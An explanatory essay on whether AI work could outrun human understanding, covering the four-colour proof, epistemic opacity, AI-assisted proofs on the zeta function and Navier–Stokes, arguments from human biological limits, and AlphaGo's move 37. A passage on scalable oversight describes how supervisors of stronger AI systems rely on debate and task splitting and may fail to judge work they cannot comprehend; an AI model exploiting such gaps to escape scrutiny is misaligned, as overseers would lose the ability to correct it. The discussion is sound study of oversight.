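# Whether AI systems could exceed human comprehension, and how the gap would be recognised

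## What it means to understand a machine's work

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and long passages of reasoning, and they outperform the people who asked for the work on a growing number of tasks. A mathematician still has to decide whether to build on a theorem that a machine proved, and an engineer whether to run code that no colleague has read. How well they can decide depends on how much of the work they understand.

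To "understand" a machine's work can mean to verify it or to comprehend it, and people can do one without the other. Verification means establishing that a result is correct. Comprehension means being able to say why a result holds or why a system acted, to predict what changes would do, and to use the idea elsewhere. It also matters who understands what. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and discusses how to specify each. The paper is about machines, but specifying the target also helps with people, since a mathematician may fully comprehend a proof without knowing how the program found it.

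### Checking, predicting, explaining and reusing

Suppose a computer splits a 300-digit number into two factors. Someone who knows nothing about factoring can check the answer by multiplying the factors on another machine. Predicting is a different skill from checking. The owner of an old car may always predict correctly that it will stall on a cold morning, without knowing what happens in the engine. A mechanic can explain the stall, and a good mechanic can apply the same explanation to a lawnmower.

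Checking belongs to verification. The other three abilities make up comprehension, and philosophers of science have concentrated on them. On Henk de Regt's account, which *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises, scientists understand a theory when they can reason about its consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. They can then also predict what would happen in cases that have not occurred. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) turns this account into a condition that a machine could meet, and adds that the machine must be able to use the consequences in a new context. It proposes a second condition, that the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert. If a machine met this second condition, a person would understand the result, which a correct answer alone does not guarantee.

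### The four-colour theorem: a proof that people could check but not survey

Mathematicians encountered the difference between checking and explaining long before modern AI. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and Appel and Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved the theorem in 1976 using a computer.

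They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of local arrangements of countries, called configurations. The list is "unavoidable", meaning that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of these configurations. Each configuration is also "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in the smallest five-colour map. That map would therefore have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain, so no map needs five colours.

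A patient reader can follow why such a list must exist. Each country becomes a point, and a line joins two points when their countries share a border. After some harmless simplification, the lines divide the plane into triangles. Each point with *k* neighbours is then given a charge of 6 − *k*. With *V* points, *E* lines and *F* triangles, the charges add up to 6*V* − 2*E*. This total is always 12, because 3*F* = 2*E* and, by Euler's formula, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Moving charge between points doesn't change the total, so some positive charge always remains, and a complete list of the configurations where it can remain is unavoidable. Appel and Haken adjusted their rules for moving charge about 500 times, until every configuration on the list was reducible.

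The proof used a computer to show that configurations were reducible, which requires working through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each one. A ring of 14 countries has about 20 million cases, according to the computer scientist Gonthier in *Formal Proof*. Haken estimated in 1978 that one configuration of that size would take a person about 3,000 hours, as Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. The final proof used 1,482 configurations, and the project took 1,200 hours on three computers. The journal's referees checked the unavoidable list from the authors' notes and ran an independent program to check the reducibility computations.

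The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem (4CT) was no longer a proof in the old sense. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, can be translated into formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could verify its computations in a lifetime; in Tymoczko's words, "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". Confidence in the theorem therefore rests partly on confidence that a machine worked properly, which is an empirical matter, so Tymoczko concluded that the proof had introduced experiment into mathematics.

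Several philosophers disagreed. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that worries about a slip give reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but do not make it a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation by hand is also partly empirical. The history of the proof supports their point, since Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, recalls that it also required investigating about ten thousand cases by hand, that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and that nobody seemed bothered about errors there.

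These replies address certainty, but for many mathematicians certainty was never the main complaint. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the capacity to verify each step, and global surveyability, the capacity to grasp why the steps together are sufficient. Experts had the global kind from the start but lacked the local kind. Even so, grasping the strategy does not explain why the number should be four. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1993) interpreted the controversy as having little to do with doubt about the theorem and more to do with people's desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

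Later events support Thurston's reading. Gonthier regarded repeated runs of the same code as weak evidence, because they cannot reveal a programmer's error. In 2005 he completed a formal version of the whole proof, in which a proof-checking program verifies every logical step. This left almost no doubt that the proof was correct, and the work also produced some new mathematics, but it did not end the wish for an explanation. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes another computer proof, with 8,202 configurations, which six researchers posted in March 2026. One of them, Carsten Thomassen, still wants a proof without a computer and a simpler account of why four colours suffice.

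Researchers have had much more success reusing the old method than explaining it. The six researchers extended it into a faster algorithm for colouring maps, which takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* countries, where the best earlier algorithm took *n*². For a million countries, ignoring constants, that is about twenty million steps instead of a trillion. They are now applying their techniques to maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

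Appel and Haken used rules of thumb to predict which configurations would prove reducible, although nobody could show why the rules worked. They could also predict what early versions of their program would do. By 1975 they no longer could, because the program was combining the methods they had programmed into it in ways that were often cleverer than their own. They later dropped that program and built the unavoidable list by hand, which is why a person can check that part of the proof in a couple of months.

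### Three kinds of gap

People can fail to understand a machine's work for different reasons. Volume gap, opacity gap and depth gap are this report's own terms for them.

In a volume gap, people could understand each part of the output but do not have time to read it all. A lawyer who receives forty boxes of the other side's letters the day before a hearing has this problem.

In an opacity gap, people can read the output but cannot see or follow the process that produced it. For example, if a bank refuses a loan because of a credit score of 580, the applicant can read the score but has no way to find out how the bank's software calculated it.

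In a depth gap, the ideas themselves are beyond any person's grasp, even with time and good teaching. No person could explain such an idea, so an example has to come from another species. No amount of training will get a dog to understand its owner's employment contract, though it can learn when its owner comes home from work.

The computer's share of the four-colour proof was a volume gap, because each case is routine and the obstacle is the number of cases. A shorter computer proof of 1997 used 633 configurations, of which 137 had a ring of 14 countries. At Haken's rate, those 137 alone would take one person some 400,000 hours, or about two hundred years of full-time work. Two hundred people could in principle do it in a year. Other proofs are far too long for any such effort. Paulson mentions a 200-terabyte proof for a problem about colouring whole numbers, and people can at most inspect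 small samples of it.

A depth gap is much harder to establish, because a failure to understand looks the same whether the idea is out of human reach or nobody has yet found a good way to explain it. Appel and Haken left open whether any proof of their theorem is "completely comprehensible by a human mathematical mind". Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs that no one could fathom in a lifetime, and describes them as both alien in structure and enormous in the number of cases. This is a forecast, and it does not separate depth from volume. Gamburd also recounts a case from the spring of 2026 that gives a reason to be slow to call a gap deep. Liam Price, working with an AI model, obtained a solution to Erdős Problem 1196, one of the many questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman then interpreted the solution and put it into a form that people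 could read. A larger group expanded it into a paper, whose key idea also gives a cleaner proof of another of Erdős's conjectures.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers call part of this problem "epistemic opacity", a term Paul Humphreys introduced in 2004 to describe computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes him as saying that most steps in these simulations "are not open to direct inspection and verification". His 2009 paper, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the definition that later writers use. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. In a proof, for example, these are the steps that help to justify the theorem. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements.

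Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. The credit score is opaque to the applicant but perhaps not to the analyst who built the model. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that Humphreys means practical impossibility, which depends on limited time, money and computing power. So even essential opacity need not be permanent. Humphreys accepts that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate.

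Humphreys's concept is wider than the opacity gap. Each step of an ordinary simulation is simple arithmetic, and people lose track because there are so many steps and they run so fast, which is closer to a problem of volume. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, add a difficulty that Humphreys later called "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that the quantities inside a network may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. A complete printout of the computation would then be of little use, however much time the reader had.

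*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* acknowledges that people can still have good grounds to trust an opaque method. Most drivers trust their brakes without knowing how they work. But such trust usually rests on past performance, which is weaker evidence when conditions change.

### What one person understands and what a profession understands

Engineers collectively understand modern processors, though no one engineer understands everything from the chemistry of the silicon to the logic of the instructions. They do so because someone can explain each part, and the specialists can question one another about how their parts interact. If understanding required one person to comprehend the whole, much of modern technology would have been beyond human understanding for decades.

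A similar case in mathematics is the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the theory of symmetry. The proof fills some ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors. No one person has read it all, yet Gamburd describes it as "understood in every part by someone". Mathematicians were not satisfied with that, and have spent thirty years rewriting the proof so that one person might understand all of it.

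Collective understanding depends on people passing it on. Thurston observed that within a specialised field, one mathematician can often convey the solution of a major problem to another in minutes, whereas a written version might take hours or days to read. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) defines collective understanding as a community's shared ability to explain, predict and contest claims about the world, which its members hand on to newcomers. An archive of correct results would not meet this definition if nobody could still explain them.

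Treating an AI system as one more specialist in the division of labour would be a mistake. Humphreys distinguished simulations from work that scientists divide. No one person understands all of the divided work, but in most simulations no human *or group of humans* can in practice reproduce or understand the process. The useful question about a piece of AI work is therefore whether each important part is understood by at least one person.

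### Why supervision depends on comprehension

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a given task. Its methods help the supervisor, for instance by having two strong systems argue opposing sides for the supervisor to judge, or by splitting a hard question into parts that a person can assess.

Comprehension matters because a supervisor who cannot judge the work can only approve everything or refuse everything. Refusing everything would make the system pointless, and neither decision would depend on whether the work is any good.

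Mechanical checking removes part of the difficulty, and a large part in mathematics, but it establishes only what somebody has stated. Gonthier ran into this limit in 2000, when he proved that part of the code for the four-colour theorem was correct and then had to ask whether his statement of "correct" was itself right. He then formalised the entire theorem to settle the question, which took until 2005. Nobody can write down a complete statement of what would count as correct for a business plan or a research programme, so someone has to judge the content. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* concludes that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

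Researchers do not yet know how far help can substitute for comprehension, and they study the question in experiments where a weaker judge supervises a stronger system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate and extra computing power for the overseer among the main approaches, and cautions that they might not scale to superhuman systems.

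## Human limits that machines do not share, and whether they set a ceiling on understanding

A supervisor can benefit only from help they can follow. One argument that people will reach a point where no help is enough starts from human biology. People tire, forget, age and need decades of schooling. Machines lack these limits or have them in a different form, so machine thought might overtake human thought and stay ahead.

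### The argument from biology

The computer scientist Alan Turing argued in a lecture of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". There would be "no question of the machines dying", and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected intellectuals to have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Scholars still disagree about how much of the lecture he meant seriously.

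In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but nobody did. His prediction about the machine's design has held up better. He expected it to need a very large number of parts working in parallel, even though he estimated that computers were perhaps a million times faster than the brain.

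In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a machine could exceed people, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people do work that other animals cannot. Bostrom also listed physical advantages. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, and their number is not limited by the size of a skull. Engineers can also copy and edit software, and some machines may be able to share memories.

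In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz compared how fast brains and language models have grown. The brains of humans and their ancestors took about 10 million years to triple in size. The number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the largest language models was growing about tenfold every year. Schwartz expected it to pass the number of connections in the human brain, about 100 trillion, by the end of the decade. He admits that this estimate is crude. A count of connections also doesn't measure understanding. Schwartz argues that human brains will not change noticeably while machines change a great deal.

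Together these writers make a case that does not depend on any one forecast. Comprehending an idea takes time, attention and memory. Human biology keeps all three within a narrow range, which evolution changes very slowly. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for machines. If machines keep using their extra time and memory to build ideas on top of other ideas, they may eventually reach some that require more of these than any person has. That last step is doubtful, because a machine with more time and memory might only produce more work of a familiar kind.

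### Fatigue

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Checking a long proof is much harder than watching a pointer, and the reader also has to notice what is missing.

A language model does not tire in this way, and it applies the same computation to page 400 as to page 1. It still makes mistakes, and on long tasks they add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never catches an error. It has a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing 1,000. Long tasks therefore depend on checking, whether machines or people do them.

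In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported a result that shows what persistence and checking can do together. The Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of the prime numbers lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2 per cent.

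Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas of its own, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude working on parts of the problem. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. They also reviewed one another's work, searched for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether anyone had found the result before, and proved it again from scratch.

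Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic believes these helped, because Claude was at first sceptical that it could make progress. So a machine can still give up too early, even if it has what Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* calls "superhuman invulnerability to boredom".

Specialists could follow the idea that worked. It combines several recent papers with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude set up a space of functions in which zeros on the line correspond to positive directions and zeros off the line to negative ones. It then used an inequality that gives a minimum number of directions from a sum and a sum of squares. In the simplest inequality of this type, if a list of numbers adds up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least 10²/20 = 5 of the numbers are not zero. In Anthropic's account, the bold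 step was to treat the positive and negative directions together instead of separately.

Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the paper, and the company published a shorter account for experts. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that this result seemed to provide one. The search produced 31 million tokens, which would take one person about nine months of working time to read. Persistence produced this long record, but people can understand the theorem without reading it, because the idea the search arrived at is well within human comprehension.

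### Forgetting

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and measured how much time he saved when he learned them again. After a day, he saved only about a third of the original time. People can also hold only about four items in mind at once, according to the psychologist Nelson Cowan's 2001 review of the experiments.

People can follow a page of physics with only four items in working memory because each item can combine many details. An experienced chess player, for example, sees a castled king as one unit, where a beginner sees several separate pieces. Schwartz thinks that physicists similarly value symmetries and good notation because they make a theory simple enough for a human mind, and that the laws of nature would be the same without them. A machine with a larger working memory might not need such symmetries and notation, so the way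 it most naturally states a result could be hard for people to read.

Machines have memory limits of their own. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for days can write far more than fits, so a person or a program has to choose what to keep. Most models also carry nothing over from one session to the next unless their developers add a way to store it. An agent can then resume its work from saved notes. A supervisor can read these notes too, but they may not contain what a person needs to understand the work, even if they contain everything the agent needs to continue it.

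### Ageing

When people die, most of what they know goes with them. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones contrasts knowledge with physical property, which one owner can hand to another. A newborn child knows almost nothing and absorbs information at a limited rate, so every generation of researchers has to repeat much of the previous generation's learning and has only the rest of its working life to add anything.

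Turing was right that machines do not die of old age, but companies retire them. A model's successor has no record of the old model's work unless someone gives it notes. This loss is less final than a death, since a company can store the old model and run it again. The loss may matter more to people than to the machines. If users have spent a year learning when a model is reliable, replacing it makes part of that knowledge out of date.

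### Learning time

Jones focuses on how long people need before they can contribute. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that a researcher must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates.

Jones looked for signs of this in 2.9 million United States patents from 1963 to 1999, and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors by matching names and postal codes with public records. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next. Among those who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The inventors whose ages he could find are not a random sample, as he acknowledges, but the trends towards teams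 and specialisation also appear in the full data.

Jones also found, unexpectedly, that inventors in fields with more underlying knowledge did not start later than those in other fields. Instead, they learned a narrower part of their field and worked in larger teams. Jones models the knowledge behind a technology as a circle. If each person can learn a fraction *b* of the circle, a complete team needs 1/*b* people, rounded up. A team therefore needs three people if *b* is 40 per cent and ten if *b* is 10 per cent. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had worked out its architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and perhaps only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, did.

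The patents Jones studied predate current AI. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) revisits his account and argues that generative AI changes how researchers cope with the burden. It describes researchers who combine narrow personal expertise with collaboration and access to a wide range of sources. Jones's evidence also concerns invention, which requires more than comprehension, since a student can understand in an afternoon a theorem that took ten years to discover.

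Machines need a lot of energy to learn, but a company has to train a model only once. Schwartz estimates that PaLM, a 2022 language model, took several months and about a million kilowatt-hours of energy to train. A version of it could solve many school and college science problems. A person needs about 16 years to reach the same level, but only 10,000 kilowatt-hours, a hundredth of the energy. The next person needs another 16 years, whereas the company can run as many copies of the trained model as it has chips for.

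### The Navier–Stokes search in working years

Copying on a large scale produced one of the best-known results of 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that a smooth fluid motion can break down, settling a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI began training the model behind these agents on 28 August 2026. On 1 September it set them to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize offered by a foundation.

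Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 hours of work, which would take one person two and a half years at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. Groups of agents tried different approaches, and the company used Codex, its programming tool, to collect and pass on each group's most useful insights. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started.

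Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 hours, or 440 working years. This is an upper limit because some agents joined later. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* estimates that the computation cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, or about $7 to $11 for each of the 880,000 hours.

The figure of 440 years does not measure how long one mathematician would have taken. Most of the agents' work probably led nowhere, and a person might have avoided some of it or never found the solution. Parallel work is also less efficient than fast work. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one. The agents also had to coordinate, sending 2.7 million messages, or about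 three per agent per hour for 10,000 agents over the full 88 hours.

The agents worked in two ways that no human team could. OpenAI replaced their model with a further trained version during the search, and the work continued. A research institute that replaced all its staff with better-trained people mid-project would lose weeks. Each agent also wrote, on average, roughly seven times as fast as a person reads. Together they produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or 97.5 billion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 6.5 million hours, or 3,250 working years, to read them.

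This is an enormous volume gap. Ten thousand readers could in principle read it all in about four months, but nobody will pay them to, and most of what they read would be abandoned attempts. The relevant text for someone who wants to understand the theorem is the 166-page proof, which would take less than six hours to read at the same speed, assuming 500 words a page. According to NPR, mathematicians were still trying to untangle it weeks later.

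Reading time is a poor guide to how much effort a text takes to understand. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which discusses how researchers should work with AI, makes the same point about checking. A short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. How long checking takes depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and what would happen if the contribution were wrong.

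The reading figures are more informative about supervision and whole fields of research. A supervisor who wants to know how the agents behaved during the search, and not only whether the theorem is true, cannot read the whole record and has to rely on samples, summaries or other machines. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts a similar problem in science if AI speeds up discovery enough. Scientists might then be unable to review enough of their own field's output, even if they could understand any single paper.

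### Ideas that no person could grasp

None of this shows that machines will have ideas beyond human reach, which would require the human mind to have a limit that more time does not remove. In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if the ways it forms concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Minds are products of biology, and different kinds have different powers and limits. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a person may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot.

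McGinn used the concept to explain why philosophers have made so little progress on consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that people could never discover that property through introspection or by observing the brain. Even if he was wrong about consciousness, it is plausible that some truths are beyond human understanding. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same brain could also grasp every truth about the world. An AI system with a different design might have different blind spots, and so might grasp some truths that people cannot.

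The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out a weakness in the comparison with animals. A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, whereas people can state the questions that McGinn thinks they will never answer. Animals therefore provide no example of a mind that understands a question but cannot understand its answer, though such minds may still be possible. The lack of an example weakens the analogy in mathematics, where people usually understand what a machine has proved and have trouble only with the proof.

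The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish being unable to represent a theory from being unable to imagine what it describes. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but mathematicians understand such spaces well enough to work with them every day. A machine's idea that seems alien might be like this, unpleasant to think about but still usable.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the argument directly to AI in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He claims that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations the systems can give. The two claims are connected because shortening an explanation so that people can understand it makes it less accurate. Suppose the bank's credit-scoring software used a neural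 network with a billion parameters to produce the score of 580. A complete explanation would include the contribution of every parameter, and no applicant could take it in. If the bank says instead that the applicant missed two payments, the applicant understands, but the explanation leaves out most of what determined the score.

Yampolskiy's argument is strong if an explanation has to be completely accurate, but hardly any explanation is. A mechanic who blames a stalled engine on a worn spark plug leaves out nearly everything about the engine, yet the driver still learns why the car stopped and how to prevent it from happening again. An explanation can leave things out as long as the omissions don't change the answers to the questions people care about. A bank's explanation that two missed payments lowered an applicant's credit score is good if they did and paying on time would raise it,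 but false if the score would have been the same without the missed payments.

In Schwartz's example from particle physics, the omitted part does matter. Physicists identify top quarks, which are unstable particles, by what they decay into. They traditionally look for familiar signs, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple measurements from the network, but it always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz attributes the network's power to the part that remains unexplained, and he expects that part to grow. He thinks it is a mistake to demand that machines explain themselves to people, and compares this to expecting to teach calculus to a cat.

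The example illustrates opacity well, but it does not show that the network has found something too deep for people to understand. Its advantage may come from a concept that no physicist could grasp, or from ten thousand small regularities, each easy to understand but too minor for anyone to look for. The network would be equally accurate in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the network and then try seriously to teach what they found.

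### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that such depth exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He draws a parallel with computers. A simple calculator can perform only a few operations, but above a low level of complexity every computer can run every program, given enough time and memory, so an old laptop can do whatever a supercomputer can, only much more slowly. Deutsch thinks that explanation has a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it. If he is right, a machine could surpass people in speed and memory, which people can extend with computers, but not in the kinds of ideas it could understand.

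Deutsch (2019) attributes this ability to creativity. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by making guesses and criticising them. He thinks they understand one another in the same way, with the listener guessing at an idea and correcting the guess rather than copying the idea directly. If Deutsch is right, a mathematician who studies a machine's proof is using the process that people have always used to understand one another.

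A common objection is that limits on a person's speed and memory matter. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, points out that computers that can all run the same programs in principle are very unequal in practice, because their memory and speed are finite. A participant in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* goes further, arguing that a finite brain can hold only theories up to a certain size, which limits which theories a person can entertain at all. Nobody can wipe and reload a brain either, so its built-in structure may restrict people permanently.

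The parallel with computers also shows less than it seems to. With enough paper, a person could carry out every step of any program by hand, including the program of a superhuman AI, but that would not show that the person understands it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any of the messages. The man has not learned Chinese, whether or not the example supports Searle's conclusion about machines.

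Deutsch's and McGinn's views are both difficult to test. Another participant in the same discussion observes that people could not notice an idea they are unable to think, and that "all we can do is notice confusion". Confusion that clears up is evidence for Deutsch's view in that one case, but confusion that lasts favours neither view.

### Explanations that take longer than a life to learn

A finite explanation could still take longer than a lifetime to learn. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read about 1.5 billion words in a fifty-year career, so an explanation of 3 billion words would take two careers. McGinn's concept of cognitive closure would not apply to it if the human mind could grasp every part. Deutsch would say that people can understand it in principle. In practice, no one will unless somebody divides or shortens it.

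At least in mathematics, proofs of this length certainly exist. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. It could then decide whether a statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether every statement of ordinary arithmetic is provable, so the maximum cannot be calculated. Some fairly short statements therefore have only extremely long proofs. Machines have limited time and memory, so the longest of these proofs are out of their reach too, but a machine could find some proofs that are too long for any person to read.

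When an explanation would take too long for one person to learn, people usually divide the work. By Jones's formula, an explanation that takes two careers to learn needs at least two people, and about a hundred mathematicians worked on classifying the finite simple groups. Division works when the parts are fairly independent but works badly when the result depends on how they interact. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and an expert on one part may not know which of these matter. A team could then have an expert on every part but no one who can explain why the whole result is true.

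A team also needs experts, and people become experts by working on hard problems themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* asks where new experts will come from if young scientists leave those problems to machines. Having fewer experts would lower the ceiling on human understanding, even if the human brain stayed the same.

Where possible, it is better to shorten the time it takes to learn a field. Jones says a scientific revolution could reduce the burden of knowledge by making a field simpler. Astronomers once needed long tables to predict the planets' positions, but after Newton a student could derive the main patterns from a few equations. Jones says better teaching could also help, though he expects physiology to limit how fast people can learn.

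Not everything can be shortened, however. Of all the strings of zeros and ones of a given length, fewer than 1 in 500 have a pattern that allows a description even ten digits shorter. If the reason for a result had no such pattern, a person could only check it or accept it. There is some reason to hope that most useful results are different. Blind search through billions of words would be hopeless even for a machine, so it has to exploit patterns to find its results, and people may be able to learn those patterns. Claude's zeta result fits this description, but nobody knows how typical it is.

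If an explanation is too long for anyone to take in, and nobody can divide or shorten it, then in practice it is as inaccessible as one containing a concept that no human brain could form. This would be true even if people could understand every sentence in it. Deutsch could still be right that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, but that wouldn't help a supervisor who has to approve the result this year.

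### People with tools

So far the comparison has been between machines and people without much help. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this comparison because biology does not fix what people can do. Modern humans differ very little in biology from people who lived thousands of years ago, but enormously in knowledge and tools. In a sense, they are already superintelligent compared with people before technology. A fair comparison would set an AI system against people who use tools, including other AI systems.

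This is a good reply to much of the argument from biology, because people who own computers that run faster than neurons can use them to make up for their own limits. Someone who has written down Ebbinghaus's syllables can look them up after forgetting them, and search software can find every passage in the agents' 130 billion tokens that mentions a particular equation. A mathematician can ask an AI system at any hour to explain one step of a proof in five different ways. If the obstacle is volume, such tools can reduce it greatly.

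The reply works less well for comprehension than for ability. When a person multiplies large numbers with a calculator, it matters little which of them does the multiplying, but it does matter who does the understanding. In the online discussion of Deutsch's view, one participant argues that when a thinker relies on a pencil, the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together, though someone like Einstein uses the pencil as a memory aid and then takes the important points back into his own thinking. A person who asks an AI system whether a proof is sound and is told only "yes" learns just the verdict.

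A fair test of whether people understand a machine's result would let them keep their tools for storage, search and calculation, since few mathematicians could pass an examination in their own work without paper. It would then ask something the machine's explanation did not cover, such as what would happen to the result if one assumption were weaker. People who can work out the answer and defend it have used the tools to extend their understanding, while those who can only pass the question on to the machine can get more done but still need some other reason to trust it.

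## Chess and Go: machine ideas taught to human champions

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became the best-known example of a machine's idea that baffled experts.

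The move was a "shoulder hit", which presses an opponent's stone towards the edge of the board from diagonally above. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, further from the edge than players normally do, which usually gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was commentating in English. A participant in the online discussion *What was so great about move 37* recalls that Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

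AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks. One network, first trained on expert games, suggested moves, and the other predicted the winner. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The next day Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move had been at the edge of AlphaGo's search until analysis of variations made it the first choice. He said he still did not really understand the mechanics.

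Players soon found some reasons for AlphaGo's move 37. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, connected it with move 15, an exchange that professionals usually play much later. Together with another stone, move 37 made the early exchange work and gained about ten points of territory.

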